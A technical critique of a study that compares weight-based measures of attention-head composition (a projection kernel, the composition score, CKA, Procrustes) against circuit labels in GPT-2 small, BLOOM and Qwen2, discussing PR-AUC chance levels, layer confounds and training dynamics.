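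Each head has one label, although many do several things. For example, head 9.9 is labeled a mover head but has a higher induction score than head 5.0, which is labeled an induction head.

### What PR-AUC measures and what chance would give

Yamagiwa and colleagues test a measure by using it to rank all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers, then going down the list. At each point, precision is the share of heads found so far that are labelled, and recall is the share of all 36 labelled heads that have been found. If the first few pairs contain eight different heads, four of them labelled, precision is 50% and recall is 4/36, or 11%. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 if every labelled head appears before any unlabelled one.

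A PR-AUC is hard to interpret without its chance level, which is about 0.25 here. In a random ranking, about a quarter of the heads found at any point have labels, because 36 of the 144 heads do. Counting a head again each time it appears would not change this, because every head belongs to the same number of pairs, 132. Luck at the top of the list raises the expected value slightly, to about 0.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

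| Measure | Q | K | V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Simpler factor score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The composition score averages 0.265, which is what a random ranking would give. Its result for K-composition is about two standard deviations above chance, and its results for Q- and V-composition are somewhat below chance. The kernel does much better for Q- and K-composition, where its results are more than four standard deviations above chance, and its precision is higher than that of the other measures at almost every level of recall. Its result for V-composition is close to chance.

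The pairs at the top of the ranking show the same difference. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew diagrams of the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each kind of composition, 60 pairs in all. Among 60 random pairs, about 4 would join two labelled heads.

| Measure | Pairs with two labelled heads | Pairs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 18 | 42 |
| Composition score | 3 | 20 |
| Composition score, folded weights | 0 | 9 |
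| Random pairs | about 4 | about 26 |

Folding layer normalisation's learned scale into the weights (the row for folded weights) makes the composition score's result worse, so the scale's absence from the original weights does not explain why the score did badly. The kernel's result hardly changes, with 17 pairs of labelled heads after folding.

### Measures that ignore overlap also do well

Procrustes similarity has the best result for values, at 0.428. It rotates either the writer's output matrix or the reader's input matrix to fit the other as closely as possible, then compares the two. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) subtracts each matrix's average column from its columns, then compares the dot products among the columns of one matrix with those among the columns of the other.

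Procrustes similarity and linear CKA don't depend on whether the writer and the reader use the same directions in the residual stream. Suppose a writer has two output directions, a reader has two input directions, and all four are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The reader receives nothing from this writer, and the composition score and the kernel are both 0. Procrustes similarity is 1, because a rotation turns one pair of directions into the other. Linear CKA is also 1, because the dot products within one pair match those within the other.

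These two measures can't detect composition, yet they beat every other measure in the test for V-composition. It must therefore be possible to do well on the test by detecting something other than composition.

One candidate is the layer a head is in. In the last three layers, 13 of 36 heads have labels, compared with 2 of 24 in the first two. Ranking the heads from the last layer to the first, without using the weights, would give a PR-AUC of about 0.34. This is well above the composition score's average and about the same as the averages for linear CKA and Procrustes similarity. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the highest-scoring pairs for both measures are concentrated in the late layers.

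The kernel also tends to be higher for late pairs, so its advantage may come partly from the same source. But 0.45 for queries and keys is clearly higher than this ranking achieves. A fairer comparison would shuffle the labels among the heads of each layer many times and check how often the shuffled labels give a PR-AUC as high as the real ones.

### Labels on heads are not labels on pairs

A more basic limitation is that the test checks scores for pairs of heads against labels for single heads. A pair that joins a previous-token head to a backup mover counts as a complete success, even though no experiment has linked the two. Only 12 of the 578 pairs of labelled heads in different layers join one of the four inhibition heads to one of the three mover heads.

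Some of the kernel's successes are doubtful. Its highest values for queries include pairs of heads that both promote or suppress names, such as 10.0 with 11.2 and 10.7 with 11.10. These heads may overlap because they handle similar information, rather than because one reads the other's output.

Other high values match known connections. For queries, the kernel's top 20 includes links from inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6 and to two backup movers. For keys, it includes links from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. The composition score's top 20 includes some links from previous-token heads to induction heads, but none from 8.10 to any of the mover heads. Merullo and colleagues found these connections more clearly by scoring one singular direction at a time. Yamagiwa and colleagues also list links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the inhibition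 heads among the relationships that Wang and colleagues reported, but none of these links appear in a diagram of the kernel's top 30 pairs.

A direct test would label pairs of heads. *Every Component Is a Lookup* does this for a different method, checking three connections from Wang and colleagues' circuit and the input each one runs through. For composition scores, one could rank all 9,504 pairs by Q-composition and count only the 12 pairs of inhibition and mover heads as correct. A randomly chosen pair would then have about a 1 in 800 chance of being correct, so a good result would be much harder to explain by the heads' layers or general similarity.

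*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) provides a larger list of 1,041 connections, from a version of the circuit that includes MLPs and separates each head's queries, keys and values. However, the paper builds this list by connecting every member of one group to every member of another, so a test against it would still treat unconfirmed individual connections as correct.

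### One task can't identify false connections

The labels come almost entirely from one task, so they give little information about the 108 unlabeled heads. Two of these heads may work together on program code or dates, but a high score for them would count as a mistake in the test. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships that the labels don't cover, and suggest repeating the comparison on other tasks with known circuits, such as completing a range of years.

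Head 4.7 has no label, so the PR-AUC test counts every high-ranking pair that includes it as a mistake, which lowers the kernel's precision. The kernel ranks many such pairs near the top, with the head as both writer and reader, and these mistakes were useful because they led Yamagiwa and colleagues to examine the head's attention. On random sequences, it gives an average of 36% of its attention to its own position, much more than other heads outside the first few layers. The researchers suggest that it reads what many earlier heads have written at a position and passes it on to later heads. It is unclear what the model gains from this, because the residual stream already carries the same information forward.

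The composition score's low PR-AUC is therefore weak evidence that its top pairs are meaningless, but stronger evidence that a search using the score would have missed this circuit.

### BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two small models with different architectures, using labels from earlier research for the indirect-object task.

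| Measure | BLOOM Q | BLOOM K | BLOOM V | Qwen2 Q | Qwen2 K | Qwen2 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 |
| Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 |
| Simpler factor score | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.145 | 0.152 | 0.379 | 0.135 |
| Linear CKA | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.088 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.133 | 0.140 | 0.169 | 0.089 | 0.101 | 0.084 |

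The kernel again has the highest average, 0.268 in BLOOM and 0.251 in Qwen2, compared with 0.141 and 0.190 for the composition score. These numbers are not comparable with those for GPT-2 small, because the chance level depends on the share of labeled heads in each model.

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are a rough reference point, because they can't detect composition. The composition score does about as well as they do in BLOOM, but in Qwen2 it does about twice as well on average and three times as well for keys, so it probably detects something about how the heads connect in that model. Qwen2 uses rotary position embeddings, which Yamagiwa and colleagues leave out of their composition score. A score that includes them, computed at suitable distances between tokens, might do better.

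The simpler factor score has a higher average than the composition score in all three models, although rewriting a head's weights can change the factor score without changing what the model computes. In BLOOM, the factor score closes about two thirds of the gap between the composition score and the kernel. Like the kernel, it leaves out the writer's W_V and the matrix on the other side of the reader's query, key or value, so some of the kernel's advantage may come from leaving out these matrices and not just from ignoring singular values. The results can't separate the two explanations, because the factor score also weights the singular directions differently.

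### Heads of the same type

Yamagiwa and colleagues also test whether heads with the same label have similar weights. They compare queries with queries, keys with keys, values with values and outputs with outputs, so the test measures similarity, not composition. For each type of head, they rank all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and count a pair as correct if both heads are of that type.

The mean PR-AUC is 0.047 for the kernel and 0.013 for the composition score. Both are low because correct pairs are rare (there are only 15 pairs of induction heads, for example), but both are well above the chance level of about 0.002. The two measures are closer on ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct pair ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.809 for the kernel and 0.785 for the composition score.

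Most of the kernel's lead in PR-AUC comes from induction heads, for which it reaches 0.229 and the composition score 0.024. Averaged over the other six types, the kernel reaches 0.017 and the composition score 0.012. For previous-token heads, the composition score does better, at 0.049 compared with 0.019 for the kernel. The kernel is thus very good at recognising induction heads by their weights, especially their keys, but this result doesn't show a large general advantage.

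### How much the two measures disagree

The kernel and the composition score perform very differently in these tests, but they rank pairs similarly overall. Their rankings differ mainly among the highest-scoring pairs, and how far agreement drops there depends on the kind of composition.

| Composition | Rank correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation, top 3% of either |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.885 | −0.251 |
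| K | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| V | 0.866 | 0.186 |

Part of this drop comes from the way the pairs are selected, although Yamagiwa and colleagues take it as evidence that the two measures behave differently for high scores. If the two measures followed a bivariate normal distribution with an overall rank correlation of 0.87, the correlation among pairs in the top 3% of at least one measure would be only about 0.2. Selection alone could therefore account for most of the drop, and for all of it in V-composition. The negative values for queries and keys suggest some additional disagreement, but the estimate is rough because the real scores are not normally distributed.

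One can avoid this problem by counting how many of the top 3% by one measure are also in the top 3% by the other. Under the same normal distribution, a little over half would be. A much smaller overlap would be clear evidence that the measures diverge at the top.

### Norms that change with depth

Depth may explain why V-composition scores in GPT-2 small tend to fall as their denominator grows. Both matrices in the score are OV matrices, whose norms rise with depth, so the denominator tends to be largest for pairs of late heads. Late heads may also use different directions from early ones. One could check this by calculating the correlation between score and denominator only among pairs from the same two layers. If it disappeared, depth would be the explanation.

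Whatever its cause, the pattern probably lowers the V-composition score's PR-AUC, because it puts late pairs lower in the ranking and labelled heads are most common in late layers.

### Scores tracked through training

Changes in a composition score during training can be informative even if its level in the finished model is hard to interpret. Two papers from 2024 show this with the same two-layer attention-only model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found that the heads of the later induction circuit began to compose between training steps 900 and 6,500, whereas the induction heads' typical attention pattern emerged between steps 8,500 and 17,000. They say that composition came before any measurable change in attention. This is slightly too strong, because some first-layer heads were already attending more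 to the previous token in the earlier period. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed heads that memorise common sequences of tokens. The K-composition scores between first-layer and second-layer heads of this type fell at first and then rose together between steps 8,500 and 17,000, which suggested that the first-layer heads had started to supply the second-layer ones. In support of this, the team found that disrupting only what these first-layer heads passed to one second-layer head that matches brackets made the model worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the time expected from the scores. The team notes that its analysis of composition scores depended on comparing different points in training. This uses each pair of heads as its own baseline, so it avoids many of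 the problems of comparing heads from different layers or with different labels.
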